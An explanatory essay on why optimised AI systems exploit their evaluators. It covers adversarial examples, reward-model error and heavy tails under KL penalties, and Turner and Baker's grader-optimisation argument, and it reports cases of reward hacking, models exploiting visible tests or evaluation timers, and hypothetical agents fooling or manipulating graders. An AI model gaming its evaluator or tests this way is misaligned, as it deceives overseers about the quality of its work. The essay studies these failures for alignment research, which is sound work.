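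minimise over weights θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the network's error. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the error largest. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep even this largest error small. If the final value is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the network.

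The trainer can't solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution. From a random starting point near the image, the program takes a small gradient step that raises the error. If this moves any pixel too far from its original value, the program moves that pixel back to the limit. After several steps, it updates the network's weights using the altered image and the original label, then attacks the updated network.

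On handwritten digits, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the single-step attack. After adversarial training, accuracy was 89.3% under a much more powerful attack, the strongest one tested. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the adversarially trained network got only 45.8% right under attack. It got 87.3% right on unaltered photographs, compared with 95.2% for a network trained the ordinary way. Later methods have improved on these 2017 figures.

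Robustness also required larger networks. Some small networks that could learn to read ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. This is the main early evidence that capacity helps. A robust network has to give the same label to a whole neighbourhood around each training image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Even with adversarial training, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once the attacker could make changes slightly larger than those in training.

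### Small perturbations and unrestricted inputs

In most early research, the attacker started from an ordinary image and could change it only slightly. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest without this limit. A classifier would have to label pictures as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the contest required it to label at least 80% of an ordinary test set correctly. An attacker could submit any picture, and would win if the human judges unanimously saw a bird and the classifier confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The researchers pointed out that a defence against small changes to every pixel doesn't protect a classifier from an attacker who rotates the image a little.

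Even this contest excluded pictures that show neither a bird nor a bicycle. Goodfellow and colleagues had studied such inputs, which they called "rubbish class" examples. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and it classified 98.35% of them as digits with more than 50% confidence. They could train a network to reject all such noise, but a single gradient step applied to the noise would still fool it.

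Evaluator exploits mostly resemble these rubbish images more than they resemble subtly altered photographs. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, obtained near-gibberish summaries, not good summaries with a letter or two changed. An optimiser's outputs can move far from ordinary ones unless a KL penalty or a similar limit keeps them close. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about malware, which doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to evade a detector.

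Robustness to small changes doesn't cover inputs unlike anything in the training data, partly because those inputs need new labels. Adversarial training can reuse the original label because a slightly altered image of a 3 is still a 3. An unfamiliar output has no labelled neighbour, so someone has to judge it. There is usually a right score, such as a low one for summaries made of stock phrases, but the trainer still has to find those summaries and get them labelled.

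A network can also resist small changes because it is insensitive to part of its input. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) describes a network for a version of the spheres task with 100 dimensions and only 90 hidden units. Small changes rarely cause it to misclassify a point. But it can respond to at most 90 directions, so an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the other ten without changing the network's answer. Russell's principle about unconstrained variables applies here, although the network, not the criterion, leaves out the ten directions.

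Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to evaluators. They argue that if a neural network defines what another system should maximise, that system has an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors, much as adversarial examples do. They conclude that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and regular tests for loopholes. They don't claim this is enough, and they list specifying human values as a separate problem.

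*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that once gaming an evaluator becomes hard enough, the optimiser may have to pursue the objective correctly. The evaluator wouldn't have to be perfect. If writing a good summary is easier for a language model than finding a string that fools the reward model, the model will write the good summary. But the summary would be good only by the standard of the criterion C, which may itself be incomplete.

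### The optimistic case

The argument for edge instantiation assumed that designers leave something out. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that modern systems fail this way. A programmer who wrote out rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but image generators trained on photographs don't. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) reports her argument and adds that language models put English adjectives in the usual order of opinion, size, age and so on, although nobody programmed the rule and the designers needn't have known it. If human values are as learnable as faces and grammar, a learned evaluator may omit very little.

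Grace's example shows that a network can learn a complicated concept in detail, but an image generator normally produces typical faces. An optimiser with a face detector as its evaluator would instead search for the picture that the detector scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues' noise images show how differently a classifier can behave under that kind of search.

Davis accepts this limit. He writes that a function that judges actions correctly almost all the time on natural inputs is not safe if it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones. But he sees some evidence that better training can fix the errors. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large changes to digits, the attack on their robust network began to alter them in ways that make sense to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Davis also cites experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which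 images optimised to fool robust classifiers also changed what people saw. He concludes that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, may fix most adversarial examples.

One reader objected in the comments that adversarial training needs a description of the attacks to defend against, but a powerful optimiser could try anything. The training also needs correct labels, which are slow and expensive to get from people, and human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own.

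### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the cure

Davis took his title from a 2018 exchange, which he quotes, about Christiano's plans for building safe AI out of machine learning. Yudkowsky named the robustness of learned functions as one of his two main disagreements with Christiano. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but that the learned function labels differently from how people intended, as with adversarial examples. He didn't think anyone would have a competitive training method free of squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people were trying to build human-level AI. He also thought no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove them.

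Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every perturbation of natural images correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work given enough of both, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Yudkowsky and Goodfellow agreed on much of the diagnosis. Yudkowsky, the main proponent of edge instantiation, also thought that trained networks misjudge unusual inputs in ways that have nothing to do with a badly chosen criterion. He denied that developers could fix this with more of the same training. He didn't rule out a better method, and said he would recommend giving Goodfellow $1 billion to look for one if Goodfellow could put it to good use.

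Their predictions were about different inputs, though. Christiano's covered perturbations of natural images, where the findings on network size gave him some support, while Yudkowsky's covered anything a powerful intelligence could find, which is closer to what an evaluator faces under heavy optimisation. Both could be right, since a network might classify every slightly altered photograph correctly and still give confident answers to inputs unlike any photograph. People have found such weaknesses even in Go programs that play far better than any human.

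Christiano expected larger networks to become robust if developers trained them against an adversary. This differs from the claim that scaling will solve the problem automatically, which *Safetywashing* (2024) lists among dubious arguments about adversarial robustness.

### What non-robustness predicts

If exploits come from the learning gap, a careful person who applied only the written standard should give them low marks, whereas under the narrow reading of edge instantiation that person should give them high marks.

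Exploits should also become rarer, or harder to find, as evaluators gain data, capacity and adversarial training. The accounts of adversarial examples disagree about which data would help. In the spheres experiment, the simpler network learned a perfect solution from enough ordinary data. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, a fragile feature remains predictive however many ordinary examples are added, so developers need examples in which the feature predicts the wrong label. For a reward model that favours length, these could be padded answers that the optimiser produced and annotators rejected. If the model still favoured padding after a tenfold increase in ordinary comparisons, that would therefore not be evidence against non-robustness.

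If exploits survive all three improvements, either the criterion is flawed or Yudkowsky was right about the squiggles. A careful judge could tell which by checking the exploits against the written standard, because only exploits of the criterion would meet it.

The non-robustness account also predicts that evaluators trained differently should have different exploits. The evidence from images fits this poorly, because adversarial examples often transfer, so an image made to fool one network also fools others. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and showed the resulting images to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Averaging several networks didn't help much. An attack on twelve networks at once fooled their combined vote on 91.1% of digits.

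Ilyas and colleagues' account can explain this. Fragile features belong to the data, so networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar ones. The team trained five kinds of network on the altered, relabelled images described earlier. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. Two reward models trained on separate samples of comparisons could therefore both overrate long answers, even if the annotators' standard didn't favour length.

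Checking whether evaluators still agree as they become more robust is a better test than checking agreement alone. An output that meets the criterion should keep its high score with a more robust evaluator, while one that relies on a fragile feature should lose it. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred less well between networks as the networks grew and as the attack used in training became stronger. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Adversarial images made against a non-robust copy of the network reduced its accuracy only to 86.0%, while those made against another robust copy reduced it to 64.2%.

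## The case that both are selection for error

An optimiser gains as much from a mistake by the network as from an omission in the criterion. If X is the total error from both sources, E − V, then the score is E = V + X, and a search for high scores selects partly for high value and partly for high error. On this view, edge instantiation and non-robustness are the same selection effect with different sources of error.

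Maier, Maier and David (2025) make this case most directly in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They treat what a model mislearns from limited data as "a second source of misspecification" and apply the same reasoning to it as to the first. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) combine insufficient data and human biases into a single error term, X. The harm from selection then depends on how often X is extreme and how it relates to the true utility, V.

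### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who choose the project with the highest estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is on average 0.85 too high, because choosing the highest favours positive errors. With 30 projects, the highest estimate is on average about 2 too high.

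Real differences between the projects weaken the effect. In a later correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three projects with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing increases from 1 to 3, the decision-maker picks the best project 98% of the time instead of 73%, and the average disappointment falls from 0.54 to 0.07.

The errors can be systematic rather than random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, then drops to zero just before the maximum dose. If the peak benefit is 1 and comes at 99% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to unlimited data has a mean squared error of only 0.003. The line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the true benefit is 0. A second model fitted to fresh data would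 make the same prediction, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

This choice lies at an extreme, as edge instantiation predicts, but the fault is in the learned model. Whether an exploit lies at an extreme is therefore weak evidence about its source.

### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options of this kind usually are. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance σ², then

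corrected estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, this halves every estimate. If the prior and the variances are right, the average disappointment disappears. The choice stays the same, though, because the ranking doesn't change.

The correction changes the choice only if it shrinks some estimates more than others. A reader of the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by almost 20 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. All nine hold 45 coins. Someone who allowed for the unreliable labels would choose the box marked 50.

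Applying this correction to a reward model requires knowing which scores are unreliable. Suppose an ordinary summary scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and a string of stock phrases scores 8 with an error variance of 99. If true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 0.08, so the summary ranks higher. If developers assumed an error variance of 1 for both, the string's corrected score would be 4, and it would rank higher instead. They could easily make this mistake if they had measured errors only on ordinary outputs.

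A wrong prior causes similar trouble. If developers think true quality has a variance of 9 when it is really 1, they will correct a score of 4 to 3.6 instead of 2. Statisticians can partly learn the right amount of shrinkage from data, and *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) fits a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. But an optimiser tends to choose unusual outputs, for which there is little data.

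The specification gap is even harder to correct this way. Developers usually measure a reward model's errors by comparing its scores with annotators' labels. If the annotators' instructions leave out accuracy, a summary with an invented happy ending gets both a high score and a high label, so the measured error is zero. To estimate that part of X, developers need a measure of V that doesn't rely on the faulty criterion.

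### Light and heavy tails

Even without a correction, selection can still be useful. Let V and X be independent and standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. An output of value v scores t only if its error is t − v, so the probability density of v at that score is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(t − v)²/2) = e^(−(v − t/2)²) × e^(−t²/4)

The last factor doesn't depend on v. The rest is a bell curve centred on t/2, so the expected value at score t is t/2. On average, half of any high score is error, but a higher score still means a better output. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average score of about 4.6 and an average value of about 2.3. With a perfect evaluator, the selected sample would have an average value of about 3.2.

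Heavy-tailed errors give a different result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. One example is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve but has a density that eventually falls only as 1/x⁴. Its variance is 3, so a fair comparison is with normal error of variance 3, for which the expected value at score t is t/4. The table gives the expected value of an output at each score when V is standard normal.

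| Score t | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

At a score of 2, heavy-tailed error does less harm than normal error of the same variance, because most of the heavy-tailed errors are small. With heavy-tailed error, expected value peaks at about 1 near a score of 3, then falls back towards 0, the average value of all outputs.

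The decline happens because most outputs with very high scores have ordinary values and huge errors. An output could score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. The second combination is far more common, because a value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a value near 0, while an error of 10 is only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5.

The table also shows that a Bayesian correction can fail even when its variances are right. Developers who knew the error had a variance of 3, but assumed it was normally distributed, would expect an output scoring 10 to be worth 2.5, when it would be worth 0.41.

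### How a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty may fail to limit the damage from errors in the reward if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit.

We can construct one by taking the rare outputs that score above some level t and raising their total probability to c/t. This adds at least c to the average score. If their original total probability was p, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

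Suppose the original policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and the optimised policy must raise the average score by at least 10. If t is 1,000, scoring above t in 1% of responses is enough, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats. If t is a million, one response in 100,000 is enough, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the original scores were standard normal, the policy with t at 1,000 would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

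The theorem assumes that the score has a finite average and depends only on the finished text, and that choosing a token has a fixed effect on the text. It doesn't assume that V and X are independent. If V is light-tailed, a very small KL also keeps the average V close to its original level. The score can then be enormous even though the outputs are no better than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that V grows without limit as developers relax the penalty if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

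The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL would more likely both grow. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, their plain-language version, notes that one of these bad policies would behave like the original model almost all the time. A reader objected that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out in training. The reply accepted the point, and the post now calls the problem difficult, rather than impossible, to notice.

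### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

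Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its responses would raise its average score by only about 0.03, at a KL of 13.35. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million samples to reach that KL. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light-tailed error, though a stronger search might have found higher scores.

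More recent evidence is less reassuring. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by choosing tokens that scored highly, whether or not they formed readable text. Such attacks can produce high-scoring nonsense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score for the same outputs rose and then fell. This is the pattern one would expect if the error in the attacked model's score were growing, although the second reward model is also only an evaluator.

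Zhang and colleagues got better results with a Rényi penalty. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, whereas the order-2 Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so rare but enormous increases in probability raise it much more. The one-in-100,000 policy described earlier has a KL of 0.0003 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 18. In the attack, the second reward model's score levelled off under this penalty instead of falling. The theorem behind the penalty limits how far the average score can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that V will improve.

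### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the effect of keeping only the top-scoring fraction of all options. They call the result weak Goodhart if further selection becomes useless and strong Goodhart if further selection becomes harmful.

Exponentially distributed errors give the weak version. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors average 0.1, stricter selection raises the average V from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. With power-law errors, stricter selection raises the average V at first, but then it falls back to 0.5. To score at least 10, a worthless option needs an error of at least 10, while a perfect one needs an error of at least 9. The higher the minimum a power-law error has to meet, the further it exceeds that minimum on average. If the density of errors falls as 1/x^3.5,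 worthless options that score at least 10 average 16.7 and perfect ones average 16.0, so among options that score at least 10, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

If V has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to V among the highest-scoring outputs. In one example where both had power-law tails and the error's was heavier, harm began only when selection was stricter than about one in four million, so a test with a few thousand samples would not have revealed it.

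The most doubtful assumption in most of these results is that error is independent of value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that light tails and independence together predict no overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models do depend on value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and distinguish four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

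| Outcome | Average V of the selected options | Correlation between score and V among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Under these definitions, the standard normal example is benign. The heavy-tailed one is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong because V falls from its peak.

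When V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected value at score t is

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the expected value is 0.67t with no covariance, 0.61t with a covariance of 0.4 and 0.86t with a covariance of −0.4. The fraction is negative only if the score and V are negatively correlated from the start. So under joint normality, if the score is positively correlated with V among ordinary outputs, expected value keeps rising with the score. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed must involve a heavier tail or a dependence that changes at the extremes.

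Kwa and colleagues give an example of how such a dependence can stop progress even with light tails. V is standard normal. The evaluator makes no errors on outputs with V above 1 or below −1, but on the mediocre ones in between it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output. As selection gets stricter, nearly all the chosen outputs have a V of at most 1.

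Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a case in which low-value options tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold score t rises, the average V of the options scoring above it falls towards the minimum of 0. A lighter tail eventually makes this average lower. When t is very high, the average is roughly proportional to 1/t² if the density of errors falls as 1/x³, and to 1/t⁴ if it falls as 1/x⁵. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case is more extreme, because V falls without limit. The errors in that case average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, but their tails are heaviest where V is lowest.

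### Which gap has the heavier tail?

Either gap can produce a heavy-tailed error. The token attack by Zhang and colleagues exploited a network's response to nonsense, which is a learning gap if the criterion is the quality of readable text. El-Mhamdi and Hoang produced a heavy-tailed error without a network, by simulating a recommender system and a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how addictive the recommended content was. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting had 56,539. This is a specification gap, because the wrong setting would still score highest if the measure were calculated perfectly.

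The distinction also matters for repairs. Suppose X is the sum of a learning gap and a specification gap, independent and normal, each with a variance of 0.5. Expected value at score t is t/2, and closing either gap raises it to 2t/3. But if one gap is heavy-tailed and the other isn't, nearly all the error at extreme scores comes from the heavy-tailed gap, and closing the other changes little. The unified view therefore turns the original dispute into an empirical question about which gap has the heavier tail, which these theorems don't settle.

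Independence between error and value is a plausible first model of a network's random misjudgements, but a poor one of omissions when resources are scarce. In the earlier budget example, the criterion was ln a and the intended value was ln a + ln b, so the error was −ln b. Taking resources away from b raised the error and lowered the value. In such a case, selection can drive V far below average, not just back to it.

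Some remedies don't require a diagnosis. Maier and colleagues argue that developers need to limit optimisation itself, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can know the tail of X in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy that carries little information about the true reward can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A sufficiently capable agent maximising such a proxy would cause a catastrophe.

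Repairing the evaluator does require a diagnosis. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends pessimistic selection for best-of-n sampling, which marks down options whose scores are uncertain. This could reject gibberish unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. It would not help with the invented happy ending if the evaluator had learned its incomplete instructions well and its score had little uncertainty.

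### Bounding or squashing the score

Developers can squash scores into a fixed range, for example by passing them through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This does not affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, because a curve that always rises keeps the outputs in the same order. A hard cap does weaken selection, whichever gap produced the high score, because it creates ties. With a cap of 4, an output that would have scored 20 ties with one that would have scored 4, so the system no longer prefers it.

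Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately making a reward heavier-tailed. They raised the magnitude of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which changed neither the ranking of outputs nor the criterion. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's scores for the outputs then rose before collapsing. Part of a tail can therefore come from the scale on which developers express the score, and squashing can remove that part. A bound also keeps the policy that Kwa and colleagues constructed from gaining much, because if every score lies between 0 and 10, changing one response in 100,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the average.

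A bounded score can still rank the worst output first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model writes the third only 2% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two. The reward weights acceptability at 60% and a spurious feature, which is strongest in the third response, at 40%, so the responses score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

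Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. As β is lowered, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at β = 0.03, then falls to 0.78 at 0.01 and 0.40 at 0.001, where the policy almost always gives the third response. The result is the same whether the spurious feature is a quirk of the network or something the criterion mistakenly rewards.

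Squashing can also create a specification gap. Researchers who train systems on Atari games often clip each change in the game score to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues say this can be harmless. They contrast it with a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers clipped the reward, the agent would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

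## The case that the fault lies in maximising an evaluation

Improving the evaluator's training or its criterion leaves the search for high scores in place. In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this search is the mistake. They considered a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, their word for an evaluator, rates them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader measures. They call this grader optimisation.

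Suppose the designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. One grader could be a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years and write down a number. Turner and Baker expect that, among the vast number of possible plans, at least one would scramble these people's judgement and make them write an enormous number. Another grader could predict the state of the world in 100 years and count the diamonds in it. The actor could exploit an error in the prediction, which belongs to the learning gap, or make diamonds that last only until the count, which belongs to the specification gap.

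In either case, the actor does not have to break into the grader and change its output. The grader can be a mathematical function that the actor uses only in its own planning.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a parable. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and she can give him one of two motives. Evaluation-child cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, while value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

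At first both children do their schoolwork. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realising it, gives higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Later he understands her ratings in detail, and his behaviour stops having anything to do with school. He finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

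Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work. In a longer version, Turner describes value-child's first morning at school, when his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream about it in maths and learn less, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compared plans by their likely results, but he wasn't trying to find the plan he would rate highest.

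Value-child can still make mistakes, and Turner and Baker doubt that anyone can avoid the optimiser's curse altogether. But someone who considers three research projects while in a bad mood will probably make only a small error, whereas evaluation-child is looking for the largest error he can find.

### What follows for the two readings

Turner and Baker noticed that their problem doesn't get easier when the goal is simple. They couldn't think of a grader that would withstand a superintelligent actor even for petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a strawberry or playing noughts and crosses. They inferred that the main difficulty doesn't come from the goal. This counts against the usual case for edge instantiation, which starts from the complexity of human values.

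Noughts and crosses is an exception if the actor can only place marks on the board, but not if it can also act in the wider world, for example by manipulating the person who judges the game. Turner accepted a similar exception when a correspondent described a grader that gives 1 point for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. No plan can fool that grader, but its designers had to know the plan they wanted already. Turner's claim concerns plans that the designers could not have specified themselves.

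Turner and Baker agree with the non-robustness reading that graders misjudge unusual inputs, but they don't expect anyone to fix this. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, and neither essay backs them with an experiment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Yudkowsky would probably agree that it is extremely hard, but the claim that it's unnecessary is new.

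The claim rests on an account of values as influences on decisions. On this account, a person who values candy has thousands of small dispositions that came from past rewards, such as picking up candy on sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy", would still value candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both probably do well at school. These dispositions direct the agent's search, and nothing searches for the input that excites them most, so they don't have to respond sensibly to every possible input. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid plans likely to fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.

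### A grader in the agent's motives or in its training

The argument is about what a trained agent wants. Turner doesn't object to using a grader in training. Suppose people watch an agent bump around a room and give it a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to the touch. The agent may come to want diamonds, or something else that tended to lead to them, and it may never represent the reward.

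This limits what the argument can explain about reward models. The language model that produced near-gibberish summaries for Stiennon and colleagues need not have been aiming for a high score, because the training algorithm did the searching. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats this as one of two ways an optimised system can come to exploit a helper model. The risk rises if the helper directly provides the training signal, or if the system becomes aware of its situation. It falls if the training goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

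Training is a weaker search than checking every possible output, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose a model writes a particular high-scoring string once in 10 million responses, and training samples a million responses. If nothing else makes the string more likely, the chance that it ever appears is about 10%. Padding is much easier to find. Some answers are a little longer than others, and if the reward model scores them higher, each round of training can make the typical answer longer. So training can exploit a reward model without an agent that wants to exploit it, especially where each small step raises the score.

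Best-of-n sampling looks more like the design that Turner and Baker criticise, since one part proposes outputs, another grades them, and only the grade determines which is chosen. But the proposing model isn't trying to fool the grader, and an exploit has to turn up by chance among the n samples. METR reports that some frontier models exploited visible tests or an evaluation's timer. These models are a closer match because they found the weakness themselves while doing the task, but their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they were pursuing a high score or only following a habit that training had reinforced.

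The proposed remedy also depends on training, since someone has to produce value-child. For diamonds, Turner suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects them. He argues that plausible accounts of such training don't require a robust objective. The reward has to be right often enough in the situations that arise in training, not for every plan a superintelligence could devise. This requirement is much weaker, but a reward model can still fail to meet it under heavy optimisation.

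### Whether the conflict has only moved

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent might trick its evaluator but thought that value-child had a similar problem. The mother might accidentally produce an "almost-value-child", who values hard challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse grades. Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and that arguments that small imperfections lead to disaster often rest on an unstated assumption of grader optimisation.

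Shah answered that he was worried about wrong values, not incomplete ones. Trainers might reward an agent for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera because they mistook the picture for real diamonds, and the agent might then come to value pictures. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, which would lead it to make diamonds during training but fill the universe with quartz later. The candy example doesn't answer this worry, because it shows that a value can survive the loss of a few dispositions, but not that training will attach the value to the right thing.

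Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, made a related objection. If he tried to build an AI that valued diamonds, its concept of a diamond might differ from his. He would then see a loophole in what the AI believed was a clever way to make lots of diamonds. With a grader, the mismatch is between the programmer's concept and the grader's, but the result looks much the same to the programmer. In his view, giving the AI its own values only seems to remove the conflict, because that description leaves out the programmer.

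Turner thought that having different values from someone doesn't mean looking for errors in their judgement. If a father likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that the father will overrate. An AI that valued paperclips would be terrible for us because it wanted paperclips and would compete with us for resources, not because it was trying to fool anyone. Turner said that value-child would kill us if he had bad values, so he wasn't claiming that direct values are always safe.

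Yudkowsky's example of smiling faces helps to separate the two positions. An AI that valued human smiles rather than a high reading from its smile detector would have no reason to make molecular smiley faces, but it might still fix human faces in permanent smiles. Turner's design therefore removes a motive for exploiting the learning gap, but an error in the AI's values does the same damage as a specification gap.

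### Whether the agent's own values are safe from its search

An agent acting on its own values can also overrate a plan and choose it for that reason. A commenter called tailcalled imagined that value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He also described how one value might deceive another, as when a person with a taste for luxury justifies buying a golden laptop by emphasising that the purchase helps the economy. He claimed only that an agent like value-child doesn't seek out such errors.

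Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thought this underestimated the danger. He argued that people already reason in the way Turner recommends, yet they fall for scams and invent cults and crazy ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ones.

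How much this matters depends on how common dangerous plans are. Suppose one plan in a million would badly fool the agent, and the agent draws its plans at random. The chance of meeting a bad one is three in a million if it considers three plans, as Turner says he usually does, and 95% if it considers three million over its lifetime. An agent that avoids suspicious ideas would face a lower risk, but only if it can recognise them. Turner said the examples of religion had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. He added that most scams and ideologies involve other people trying to persuade the victim, whereas value-child isn't trying to persuade himself.

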